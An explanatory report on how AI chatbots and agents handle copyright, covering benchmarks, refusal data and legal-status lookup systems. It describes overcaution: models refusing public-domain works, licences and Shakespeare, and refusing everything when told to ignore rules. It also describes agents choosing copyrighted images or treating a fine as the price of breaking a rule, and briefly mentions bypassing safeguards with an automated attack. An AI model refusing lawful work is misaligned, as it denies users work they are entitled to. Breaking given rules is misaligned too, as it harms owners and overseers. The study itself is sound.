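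| Song language | Request in English | Request in French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 94% | 100% |
| French | 64% | 90% |
| Korean | 26% | 94% |
| Chinese | 20% | 96% |

The songs differ between rows, so some of that variation could come from how well the model recognised them. Comparing columns is cleaner because the songs stay the same. Asking for Chinese songs in French instead of English raised the refusal rate from 20% to 96%, although the language of a request doesn't change who owns a song.

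GPT-4o refused everything, so the problem isn't universal. Claude 3.5 Haiku also refused nearly everything, but it turned down only 28% of requests for Korean songs written in Chinese. When it did answer these, it gave very little of the real lyrics, so it had probably invented most of what it wrote. Invented lyrics rarely infringe copyright, but they don't help the person who asked.

German-language publishers complain that chatbots protect Mickey Mouse but not the publishers' own characters. Chen and colleagues' results make it more plausible that protection can depend on language, at least in some models. Testing whether over-refusal also varies by language would require asking chatbots for public-domain texts in several languages, such as Goethe's poems in German and Korean.

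### Whether newer models do better

Nobody appears to have repeated either book test on 2026 models, so there is no evidence that the gap has widened or narrowed. The gaps of 55 points for GPT-4 and 47 for GPT-4o don't show a trend, because the prompts were different. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) is the closest newer comparison and covers models released up to December 2025, but it tests agents carrying out tasks, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the book tests.

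Newer evidence suggests that chatbots still refuse to reproduce material anyone may copy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found GPT models citing copyright when they refused to repeat passages from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. In May 2026 the programmer freedomben reported in *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy* that a content filter had blocked Claude four times from adding a standard open-source licence to a project. Anyone may copy that licence word for word, and programmers have to include it with their software. A month later a developer named Daniel asked on Google's forum why Gemini's RECITATION filter was stopping work on legal documents.

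The last two are individual complaints about filters, which may have little to do with what the model learned. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that such blocks generally come from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing "pre-existing materials". Dickens's novels fit that description as much as J. K. Rowling's do, so a filter that blocks *A Tale of Two Cities* is working as Anthropic designed it, even though copyright law doesn't require the block.

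OpenAI has also restricted more than copyright law requires in at least one way. In July 2026, ChatGPT began blocking direct requests to copy an author's style, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style* (2026). US copyright generally doesn't protect style, although an imitation can infringe if it is too similar to a particular work.

### How training can produce a proxy

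Companies train a model to refuse by giving it example requests with the answers they want and adjusting it until its answers match. This reinforces any rule that fits the examples, even one the company didn't intend.

Suppose a company has 1,000 example requests naming famous works, 970 of which are protected (an invented figure). Two rules fit them almost equally well:

| Rule | Correct on 970 protected | Correct on 30 free | Correct overall | Refusal gap |
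| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse if famous | 970 | 0 | 97% | 0 points |
| Refuse if protected | 970 | 30 | 100% | 100 points |

Refusing by copyright status can be only three percentage points more accurate than refusing by famous name. To gain those points, a model has to work out each title's legal status, which is much harder than recognising a famous name. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might be satisfied with the 97% scored by a model that refused by name, even though that model would be refusing every request for a public-domain work.

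Labelling mistakes make this worse. The people or models labelling the examples may well think that Sherlock Holmes is still under copyright. If they wrongly mark 16 of the 30 free requests as ones to refuse, "refuse if famous" matches 986 labels and the true rule matches only 984, so training would favour the proxy.

Real training sets can be even more lopsided. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined data for safety filters that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. None of the answers to harmful prompts in one dataset, and 0.26% in another, were harmful and also contained a refusal. Filters could therefore learn that an apology means a safe answer. When the researchers put a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of harmful answers, each of the seven filters they reported on passed some answers it had previously caught.

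A learned refusal can depend entirely on which books researchers label as protected, even if those books are in the public domain. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stopping a model from reciting protected books. To avoid legal restrictions, it labelled five public-domain novels as protected, including *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*, and treated *Alice in Wonderland* and four other public-domain books as harmless. One method trained the model to prefer a refusal over a quotation, and almost eliminated word-for-word copying from the five "protected" novels. Another added a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and blocked 84% of questions about events in those novels, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula.

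Instructions can also make models refuse to quote public-domain books. Liu and colleagues told three open-weight models that the requested material was copyrighted and that they must not copy it. The models refused 64%, 96% and 100% of the requests, although all the books were in the public domain. The researchers take this as proof that the models can't tell public-domain books from protected ones under such a prompt. But the models may simply have been following the instruction, as a chatbot normally should. Either way, a company that puts a false statement about copyright in its hidden instructions can expect the model to act on it.

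Training doesn't always end in a crude proxy. GPT-4o's gap of at least 94 points on direct requests rules out "refuse if famous" for that model, since the public-domain list includes *Pride and Prejudice* and *Hamlet*. But old classics may be the easy case, because web pages repeatedly describe them as public domain, while decades of text describe a novel that became free last January as protected.

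### What trigger words show about copyright refusals

The best general evidence that models refuse because of surface cues comes from harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest (2024) is a set of handwritten safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). OR-Bench (2025) expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Both found that models often refuse harmless requests containing alarming words, but neither showed how much each word contributes.

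In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts that eight open-weight models had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When asked in a separate chat, one model could usually identify the word that didn't belong, but adding the word still made it refuse more often.

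They also took harmless prompts that the models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym. That cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. The meaning stayed the same, so the wording itself must have caused some of the refusals.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced how training creates such cues. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, including a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. They then tried harmless versions, such as how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally. The model had refused under 4% of these before training and refused all of them afterwards. It had apparently learned to refuse requests that mentioned filing cabinets, as well as requests about theft.

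Adding harmless examples to the training data helped only if they were similar to the harmful ones. With about 22,000 general examples, the model still refused 96% of school mathematics problems. With just 248 examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful requests, it refused 1%. However, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from about 1% to 8%.

For copyright, equivalent examples would be pairs such as *A Farewell to Arms* (1929), which is in the public domain in the United States, and *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1940), which isn't. Hemingway wrote both and both are famous, so a model couldn't use the author's name or the book's fame to tell which one is under copyright. A few hundred such pairs might teach a model more about copyright than thousands of unrelated questions.

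These experiments make it plausible that a name such as "Disney" triggers refusals by itself, but they don't show that it does. Zhang and colleagues studied words associated with harm in fairly small models, and the model that Xue and colleagues trained refused far more than a commercial chatbot would. Reading prompts more carefully would fix many refusals of the XSTest kind, because the prompt itself shows that, for example, stopping a computer program is harmless. Fixing a copyright refusal may also require a fact from outside the prompt, such as that *A Farewell to Arms* entered the public domain in 2025.

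Zhang and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. A tester could ask a chatbot for the opening of Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, then send the same request with a remark that the user has just seen the Disney film. The book is in the public domain either way, so if the chatbot refused more often after the remark, Disney's name would be the likely cause.

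## Copyright-Bench: agents that can look up the legal status

A chatbot that refuses to quote *A Farewell to Arms* may lack the information that its US copyright has expired. By contrast, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and these agents could open a file that listed the legal status of every picture. When the user didn't mention copyright, the agents still chose copyrighted pictures in about 38–50% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

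### Two hundred photographs that look alike

The agents worked for an imaginary hiking business. They had to choose one photograph from a folder of 200 for a website's homepage, for T-shirts and caps, or for the cover of an investor presentation. Half the photographs came from the US National Park Service and are in the public domain, because US copyright doesn't cover the federal government's own works. The other half came from the stock library DepositPhotos and are under copyright.

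Hui and colleagues paired each free photograph with a copyrighted one that had similar content and a similar score from software that rates how attractive pictures are. People then checked that the pairs were comparable and that no picture had a visible watermark. An agent could list the files, get a written description of a picture, or read its metadata file, where the copyright field contained either "©2025 Deposit Photo" or "U.S. government work product; public domain".

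The photographs had no famous name attached, so fame couldn't influence the choice. The agents also never needed to refuse, because a free photograph was always suitable for the task. Hui and colleagues therefore measured a violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent chose a copyrighted photograph.

Copyright-Bench used four versions of each request. The neutral version didn't mention copyright. The reminder asked for an image that the user could use under US copyright law. The hurried version asked for a quick answer. The dismissive version also asked for a quick answer and told the agent not to worry about whether copyright law allowed the user's use of the image. Each model completed 240 runs for every combination of task and prompt. For comparison, 176 people did the same tasks online without knowing that the study was about copyright.

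### Violation rates under the four prompts

These are the violation rates, averaged over the three tasks:

| | Neutral | Reminder | Hurried | Dismissive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Proprietary models** | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39% | 12% | 41% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42% | 15% | 44% | 29% |
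| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 16% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 47% | 37% |
| **Open-weight models** | | | | |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen-3VL | 47% | 21% | 50% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 49% | 23% | 53% | 62% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| **People** | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

Under the neutral prompt, the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, beat random choice by only 12 points, and Llama-4-Scout scored exactly the same as random choice. People did about as well as Opus.

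The task made almost no difference. Each model's three neutral rates, including Opus's, lie within one point of each other. Such close agreement would be unusual in independent runs, because a rate near 40% measured over 240 of them typically varies by about three points. The three tasks may have shared the same file arrangements, which would make them closer to one experiment than to three independent ones.

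A reminder cut every model's rate by at least half, to between 10% and 25%. However, the reminder prompt also required the agent to explain why its choice complied with copyright law. Part of the improvement may come from this requirement, which gives the agent a good reason to look for the copyright notice.

People improved even more, to 0% on two tasks and about 7% on the third. Judging from the percentages, there were about 15 people per task, so the 7% was probably one person. Only about 44 people received the reminder, too few to establish that people are more careful than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 10%.

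### When the user says not to worry

In the dismissive prompt, the user said not to worry about copyright. Surprisingly, all seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted photographs under this prompt than under the neutral one. All four open-weight models chose more, and so did people.

The hurried prompt is a better baseline for the dismissive prompt than the neutral one Hui and colleagues use, because it differs from the dismissive prompt only in the sentence about copyright. That sentence cut Opus's rate from 40% to 21% and raised Llama-4-Scout's from 54% to 66%.

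Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even an instruction to disregard it, may make a model more careful. If they are right, the word "copyright" itself acts as a cue, since the sentence containing it doesn't identify which photographs are free to use.

Another explanation is that the models react to the dismissal. Companies train models to be wary of users who ask them to ignore rules, so "don't worry about whether I have the right" may resemble the start of a harmful request. It could also change what the agent assumes about the user. An agent that finds a stock photograph in a client's folder can reasonably assume that the client has paid for it, but may conclude otherwise if the client tells it not to worry about the rights.

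The best evidence for a reaction to the dismissal comes from a test of website scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, asked six agents to scrape 1,626 popular sites that prohibit it and 269 that don't. The prohibitions come from the sites' terms of service and from robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. These rules are separate from copyright, but the test included both permitted and prohibited sites, so it allows a refusal gap to be calculated. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

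| What the user added to the request | Prohibited sites refused | Permitted sites refused | Refusal gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction to comply with the site's rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 24 |
| The full text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75 |
| An instruction to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1 |

Claude refused far more often when the user told it to ignore the rules than when the user told it to follow them. When told to ignore them, it stopped distinguishing prohibited sites from permitted ones, so its almost perfect compliance on the prohibited sites is misleading on its own. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found blanket refusals, which they think the wording may have triggered through Claude's safety training.

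They also tried a prompt that only mentioned rules, "Note that most websites have legal terms and policies regarding scraping". No agent complied on more than 6% of the prohibited sites. For scraping, at least, only mentioning the rules had almost no effect, while a prompt that dismissed them made Claude refuse nearly everything. This favours the second explanation, although a model may respond differently to "copyright" than to "legal terms".

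More legal detail can even make agents less careful. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing agents under a regulation that required them to use certified suppliers, who cost almost twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated only the requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. The model seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

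The split between proprietary and open-weight models may also be less general than it looks. The proprietary models in Copyright-Bench come only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the scraping test, the instruction to ignore the rules cut the compliance of xAI's Grok, which is also proprietary, from 11% to 0.6%. The difference may depend on how each company trains its models rather than on whether it releases them for download.

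A tester could check whether the word "copyright" alone reduces violations by adding a neutral mention of it to the hurried prompt, such as a line saying that the hiking website will include an interview with a copyright lawyer. If violations fell as much as they did under the dismissive prompt, the mention would be enough to explain the effect.

### Why agents chose copyrighted photographs

Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Qwen-3VL, reading the agents' tool calls and whatever reasoning was available.

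| What happened | Share of violations |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never read the metadata | About 45% |
| The agent read the notice but chose the photograph anyway | About 25% |
| The agent recognised the risk but put the user's instructions first | About 10% |
| Other errors, such as referring to a file that didn't exist | About 20% |

In the largest group, the agent checked only that the picture suited the task. The instructions told it to inspect every image, but it apparently treated looking at the picture as enough. A better understanding of copyright law wouldn't fix this, because the agent never reached a legal question.

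Some agents in the second group lost track of which files they had identified as copyrighted. Others assumed that the user had a licence because the photograph was in the project folder. The benchmark counts this assumption as a mistake, but it isn't foolish, since "©2025 Deposit Photo" identifies the owner and would also appear on a photograph that the business had properly licensed. Hui and colleagues had themselves licensed these pictures from DepositPhotos. Still, a careful agent would have chosen a free photograph or told the user that it was assuming a licence.

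The purchasing agents failed differently. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning. The rule was in their prompt, so they didn't have to look for it.

This difference also affects how much a reminder can help. *HireWatch* (2026), which tested whether models choose unlawful job interview questions, found that an instruction to follow the law improved compliance but that adding the legal text didn't help further. In the scraping test, the full text of a site's rules made a large difference. A model has probably learned general employment law in training, but it is much less likely to know one website's terms or who owns one photograph, so it needs to look those up.

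### What happened without the notices

Hui and colleagues also ran the test with the copyright notices and licence information removed from the metadata. Since the photographs look alike, an agent should then have had no way to tell which were free, and a reminder shouldn't have helped. These are the violation rates for three models on the website task:

| Model | Notices present, neutral | Notices present, reminder | Notices removed, neutral | Notices removed, reminder |
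| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 17% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 24% | 68% | 46% |

The reminder still worked. GPT-5.2 did almost as well without the notices as with them, so it probably got much of its information elsewhere.

File names are one possible explanation, and Hui and colleagues list them among the weaker clues that remained. One agent invented a file called "nps_150.jpg", which suggests that the real Park Service files had names like that. The one copyrighted file the paper shows is called "6vxJtUBe.jpg". An agent that favoured files beginning with "nps" would score well by using a proxy for legal status, but would fail if someone renamed the files. Hui and colleagues don't test this explanation.

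Llama-4-Scout's results are also hard to compare with random choice, because it chose copyrighted photographs 68% of the time without notices. It apparently preferred something about them despite the matching, so its 50% under the neutral prompt reflects some use of the notices. When the user told it not to worry about copyright, its rate on this task rose to 65%, close to its rate without notices.

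Access to more information didn't reliably help either. When Hui and colleagues added a web search tool, Gemini 3 Flash's neutral violation rate on the website task rose from about 43% to 50%. The search may have made the model less likely to use the metadata in the folder.

### Earlier tests of copyright notices

Two earlier studies showed models a copyright notice directly, so the models didn't have to open a file to find it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, gave six text models passages from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and asked them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. Some passages had their original notice, some had only "All Rights Reserved", and some had none.

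Five of the six models behaved almost the same whichever version they received. The exception, GPT-4 Turbo, copied less when a notice was present, and less still when the notice was the detailed original. But it was far from consistent over the whole test, refusing 53% of requests to repeat a passage, 19% of those to translate one and none of those to paraphrase one.

The study also varied the wording of the request. Adding the word "copyrighted" before "paragraph" reduced GPT-4 Turbo's copying. The warning "Don't follow the instructions if the input contains copyrighted content!!!" reduced it more, and repeating the warning ten times reduced it slightly further. The one-word change is the clearest evidence in these studies that the word itself affects behaviour, because the passage and the task stayed the same. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because the word also gives the model information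 about the passage.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* repeated the experiment with twelve vision-language models and 50,000 pairs of requests and copyrighted material. Notices reduced copying in nine of the twelve, but usually not by much. The table gives average refusal rates for the four models that people use through a company's service:

| Model | No notice | "All rights reserved" in text | Original notice in text | Original notice in the image |
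| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Claude 3.7 refused four times as often when the original notice appeared in the text, while Gemini 2.0's refusal rate hardly changed. GPT-4o responded to a notice in the text but not to the same notice in the image, although the material was equally protected in both cases.

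A copyright notice doesn't reliably indicate a work's legal status. Works published in the United States since March 1989 don't need one to be protected, so removing the notice from a modern novel doesn't put it in the public domain. A publisher can print a notice in a new edition of Dickens because the introduction is new, even though the novel remains in the public domain. Both studies report the effect of notices only for protected material, so they don't show whether such a notice would make a model wrongly refuse to copy the Dickens novel. Some models probably would refuse, since the open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested refused most requests for public-domain books after a prompt falsely described the books as copyrighted.

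### Photographs are easier than split characters

Each photograph in Copyright-Bench has one legal status, stated in one line of metadata. The 1928 Mickey Mouse has no such line, so an agent choosing a picture of him would have to check the date and originality of each feature the picture shows. A notice on the file wouldn't replace this check, because a new drawing of the 1928 Mickey can have its own copyright even though the character is in the public domain.

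Agents that often skip a one-line label are unlikely to do that longer job without help. The reminder results are more encouraging because they suggest that a simple instruction can greatly change an agent's choices when usable clues are available.

The benchmark also doesn't penalize an agent for avoiding material it could lawfully use. An agent that always chooses a Park Service photograph gets a perfect score. Since none of the pictures is famous, the test can't show whether a famous name would override a clear label.

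A small change would test both. The folder could include stills from *Steamboat Willie*, correctly labelled as public domain, beside copyrighted drawings of an unknown cartoon mouse, and the user could ask for a mouse to put in a short film. An agent that followed the labels would choose a still of Mickey, while one that reacted to his name or Disney's would probably choose the unknown mouse despite its copyright.

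## Systems designed to check legal status

The agents in Copyright-Bench could read each photograph's legal status in a file. A chatbot that receives a request for *A Farewell to Arms* or the 1928 Mickey Mouse has no such file, so its developer has to supply the status some other way. Researchers have built systems that look up the status on the web, learn from public-domain pictures, or learn from lawyers' judgements. None can yet reliably separate a character's public-domain features from its protected ones.

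### Looking up the status of a book

Besides testing chatbots, Liu and colleagues built a defence, also called SHIELD, that works around an existing model without retraining it. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A detector compares the request with a database of known texts. It flags a text when it finds five matches in a row between short sequences of words, and it also uses the title and author.
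2. A verifier looks for the title on Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run library of public-domain books. If the title isn't there, the verifier asks the AI search service Perplexity for its copyright status.
3. The system stores the answer for a limited time, so that the next request for the same book doesn't need a search.
4. If the book is free, the request goes to the model unchanged. If it is protected, the system adds examples that show the model how to refuse to copy the text but still answer questions about it, such as who Harry Potter's best friend is.

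These are the refusal rates for books with the defence switched on, and the refusal gap before and after:

| Model | Protected books refused | Free books refused | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2% | 47 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3.5% | 6.5 | 96.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97% | 3.5% | −0.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 17% | −17 | 75 |
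| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 75% | 0 | 25 |

The public-domain half of the test was very easy, so the large gaps mostly show that a hand-sorted list works for the books on it. The detector's database contained only texts that Liu and colleagues had chosen as protected. The detector therefore did not flag Dickens, and the verifier was never tested on whether it could identify his work as public domain. Every figure for public-domain books was the same with and without the defence.

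The 20 books whose status varies by country are a better test, and the defence did badly on them for American users. With the defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose from 2.5% to 100%, although at least eight of the books were already in the public domain in the United States. One of the eight, *Zuleika Dobson*, is on Project Gutenberg, so a working check should have allowed it. Liu and colleagues say they checked each title's status by hand in their experiment, so the automatic verifier may not have run for these books.

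The verifier's question to Perplexity about a title's copyright status also doesn't name a country, so the answer could be right in the United States but wrong in the United Kingdom. The question includes a sample answer describing a public-domain book, which might bias the search service towards that answer.

Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75% of the requests for free books because SHIELD can only add refusals, not remove them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the system could use an automated attack to bypass the model's safeguards whenever a book is free. Telling the model what the lookup found would be simpler. Falsely telling open-weight models that free books were protected made them refuse, so telling a model that a book is free when it is might reduce refusals, but the study didn't test this.

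The checks take little time. For protected books, checking only the request cut Llama 3's average time from 0.42 to 0.18 seconds, because a refusal is shorter than a book excerpt. Checking the answer as well raised the average to 0.66 seconds. For public-domain books, neither version added more than about 1%.

### Why an expiring record copes better with 1 January

The SHIELD paper contains an example of how copyright facts go out of date. It says that texts published before 1924 are in the public domain in the United States. That cutoff was right in 2019, but it had moved to 1929 by the time the paper came out in 2024.

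Retraining a model each January would mean updating its answers about every title whose status had changed without changing its answers about other titles. A system that uses stored records avoids this because each record expires and the next request triggers a new search.

The time limit on stored results still matters. If a system with a 30-day limit looks up a 1931 novel on 20 December 2026 and stores "protected", it will keep refusing until 19 January, although the novel enters the public domain on 1 January. Making every record expire at the end of the year would prevent those 18 days of over-refusal, but would require one extra search per title.

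A new search helps only if it finds a current page. Popular Science's *Disney finally relinquishes ‘Steamboat’ Mickey Mouse to public domain* describes the public-domain Mickey as black and white, and The Public Domain Review's *As Loud as a Mouse* describes him as gloveless. Both descriptions fit the 1928 films. A verifier that relied on them in December 2026 would wrongly treat Mickey's gloves as still protected.

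*Bridging the Copyright Gap* proposes a similar system, CopyGuard, for models that also process images. According to the paper, compiling a complete, current dataset of copyrighted works is impractical because new works keep appearing and old ones change status. CopyGuard therefore looks for a copyright notice in the material and can also check the status with an outside tool. However, it counts anything with a notice as copyrighted, so it could wrongly protect the public-domain text in a new edition of Dickens.

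### Training on three free films

A developer could instead try to build a generator that draws only the public-domain version of a character. Pierre-Carl Langlais, who publishes as Pclanglais, tried this in January 2024 with Mickey-1928. He fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on 96 stills, with 40 from *The Gallopin' Gaucho*, 34 from *Steamboat Willie* and 22 from *Plane Crazy*.

The stills are only a small addition to what the generator had already learned. Langlais used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original model's numbers alone and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, LoRA learns two much thinner tables, B and A, and the model then uses

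W + B × A

The correction is 23.4 megabytes, while the base model is several gigabytes. Whatever Stable Diffusion XL had learned about the modern Mickey is still in its original weights, W. The correction pushes the pictures towards the 1928 design, but it probably works less well for scenes unlike the stills, such as a pop-art Mickey in Paris, where the generator relies more on its earlier training.

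Cartoon Brew reported that the pictures often had features that weren't in the 1928 films, and blamed the base model. It didn't count how many did, so the frequency is unknown.

The training data may not be entirely free of copyright either. Langlais describes the stills from *The Gallopin' Gaucho*, which make up 42% of the set, as colour images. The 1928 film was black and white, so the stills presumably come from a later coloured copy. A coloured version can have its own copyright if the colouring involved enough creative choice.

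An expanded version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has a clearer problem because its maker added a still from *Get a Horse!*, which remains under copyright. The maker chose it because it shows the old designs, but Disney released the film in 2013. The maker also added three stills from *The Mad Doctor* (1933) and described everything in that cartoon as public domain "except for the dog". Making such an exception is the right way to handle a split character, but this one is already partly out of date because Mickey's dog, as he looked in *The Picnic*, has been in the public domain since January 2026.

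Training a generator from scratch on public-domain pictures would remove the base model's influence. The generator would need retraining each January, however, because a model trained only on the films of 1928 might never draw the gloves. In a comment that Cartoon Brew quoted, Langlais supported training models openly on 20th-century culture but argued that longer copyright terms had made this impossible.

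### Training on lawyers' judgements

In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a language model to offer something lawful instead of refusing. They called the model FUA-LLM, for "fair use aligned". They first trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 252 summaries of US court cases about fair use.

The dataset has 18,000 examples, made from 9,000 prompts with two answers each. The prompts cover nine risky categories, including fan fiction, translations and word-for-word excerpts. OpenAI models wrote the prompts, and experts checked them. Ten copyright lawyers helped build the dataset, and lawyers judged which answer in each pair was better. A method called direct preference optimization then adjusted the model to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

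The main score combines helpfulness (H) with safety from infringement (S), both between 0 and 1. With equal weights, it is

score = 2 × H × S ÷ (H + S)

A bare refusal might be perfectly safe (S = 1) but barely helpful (H = 0.1), for a combined score of only 0.18. An answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.75 for safety would score 0.77.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.04 for the plain model, 0.21 with SHIELD and 0.76 with FUA-LLM's training. The longest sequence shared with the protected text fell from 7.2 for the plain model to 2.1 with SHIELD and 3.3 with FUA-LLM. FUA-LLM copied slightly more than SHIELD but gave much more useful answers. Lawyers rated its answers 8.1 out of 10 on average, but the paper gives no lawyer ratings for the other systems. The first version of the paper also reported up to 20% fewer problematic outputs, but Sen Sharma and colleagues dropped that figure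 from the abstract of the published version, which renames the system LAW-LM.

Some of the alternatives are good. When a user asked for a song like Olivia Rodrigo's "Good 4 U" set in a historical romance, the model wrote a new poem about heartbreak. But the paper's examples include clear mistakes about legal status. When a user asked for the first stanza of Shelley's 1820 poem "Ode to the West Wind", the model declined, saying the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection". In another answer, the model treated *Hamlet* as protected.

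The training probably encouraged this mistake. Fair use is a defence for copying protected work, so it matters only after the work is found to be protected. One of the four factors courts weigh is how creative the work is, and the model seems to have treated creativity as evidence of copyright. Creativity is another proxy, and it fails for Shelley and Shakespeare because their works are creative but in the public domain.

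The complete system first runs a web search, then sends only requests that appear to involve protected work to FUA-LLM. If the search is correct, the Shelley request goes to an ordinary model. Sen Sharma and colleagues don't report how often the search is correct, and their nine categories all describe infringement, so their results can't show whether the system avoids restricting requests that involve unprotected works.

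### Systems that examine features

For pictures, *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to the courts' method. It compares a generated picture with a specific protected one. A vision-language model breaks both pictures into elements such as composition and colour, and another model removes whatever copyright doesn't cover, including elements from public-domain sources. Three models then score how similar the remaining elements are and revise their scores for up to five rounds, with each model given the others' reasons. Another model then gives a verdict. If the score is too high, the system rewrites the prompt and generates another picture.

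This resembles the filtering that many US courts apply before they compare two works. The filter is weak for Mickey because the method doesn't look up when each element first appeared, so the vision model has to rely on what it learned in training. If that training ended in 2024, the model may well keep the gloves in the comparison and count them as a sign of infringement.

*PolicyShiftGuard* instead uses triggers that can block a picture and exemptions that can cancel the block. An exemption for public-domain versions would fit easily. But its character trigger treats the outfit, colours and silhouette together as signs of who the character is, without dating each feature separately. No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to date them separately.

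Checking features separately may also be the wrong approach in some cases. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that a picture can infringe if the character is still clearly recognisable, even after someone changes its visual markers. That is a good reason not to rely on a checklist for Batman, but recognisability can't settle whether a picture of Mickey infringes, because anyone may draw a recognisable 1928 Mickey.

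### A record for each feature of Mickey

SHIELD's lookup could work for a split character if it stored one entry per feature instead of one per title. Part of Mickey's record might look like this in December 2026:

| Feature | First known work | Date | Country | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic mouse, bare hands | *Steamboat Willie* | 1928 | United States | Free since January 2024 |
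| White gloves | *The Opry House* or earlier | 1929 at the latest | United States | Free since January 2025 at the latest |
| Red shorts | Disputed | Disputed | United States | Probably free |
| Pear-shaped body | A later cartoon | Late 1930s | United States | Protected until the mid-2030s |
| Basic mouse, bare hands | *Steamboat Willie* | 1928 | Countries that count from the author's death | Needs a lawyer |

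Suppose a user in Chicago asks for a black-and-white drawing of Mickey Mouse in white gloves, waving from a stage. The system looks up two features, the basic mouse and the gloves. Both are in the public domain in the United States, so it accepts the request. The stage and the lack of colour are too ordinary to need an entry.

The user hasn't mentioned Mickey's body, but the generator has to draw one, so the system adds the round body and thin limbs of the early cartoons to the prompt. A vision model then lists the features in the finished picture, and the system looks those up too. If Mickey has a pear-shaped body, the system generates a new picture.

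The system gives different answers on different dates from the same record. In December 2023 it would have declined to draw Mickey. In December 2024, on the usual reading of the film dates, it would have offered him with bare hands. From 1 January 2025 it would have drawn the gloves as well, without any retraining.

### Where the record fails

No official register lists which character features are in the public domain, and there is no complete public register even for whole books. Liu and colleagues found that the US Copyright Office's catalogue lists registrations but not current status, that Open Library's data omits status, and that Project Gutenberg has only some of the public-domain titles. To find out which of Mickey's features are in the public domain, someone would have to watch the cartoons, look through old posters and search for renewals, as Jenkins and Boyle did for Popeye's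 spinach.

The recorded first appearance of a character's feature is only the earliest one anybody has found. If an older poster shows the feature, it may have entered the public domain sooner than recorded, and a system that relies on the later date will over-refuse. A poster with a false early date can make the system allow a feature that is still under copyright. The record should link to its evidence so that someone can correct it.

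Originality is harder to record, because lawyers can agree on every date and still disagree about whether red shorts are original enough to be protected. The company could enter a probability instead of "free" or "protected", but the uncertainty grows with each disputed feature. If a picture has three disputed features, each with an independent 90% chance of being free, the chance that all three are free is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

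Even a picture made entirely of public-domain features can raise a copyright problem. In the *Wizard of Oz* case, the Eighth Circuit objected to combinations of public-domain pictures and phrases that evoked the film's Dorothy. A record with one row per feature can't show the effect of combining them.

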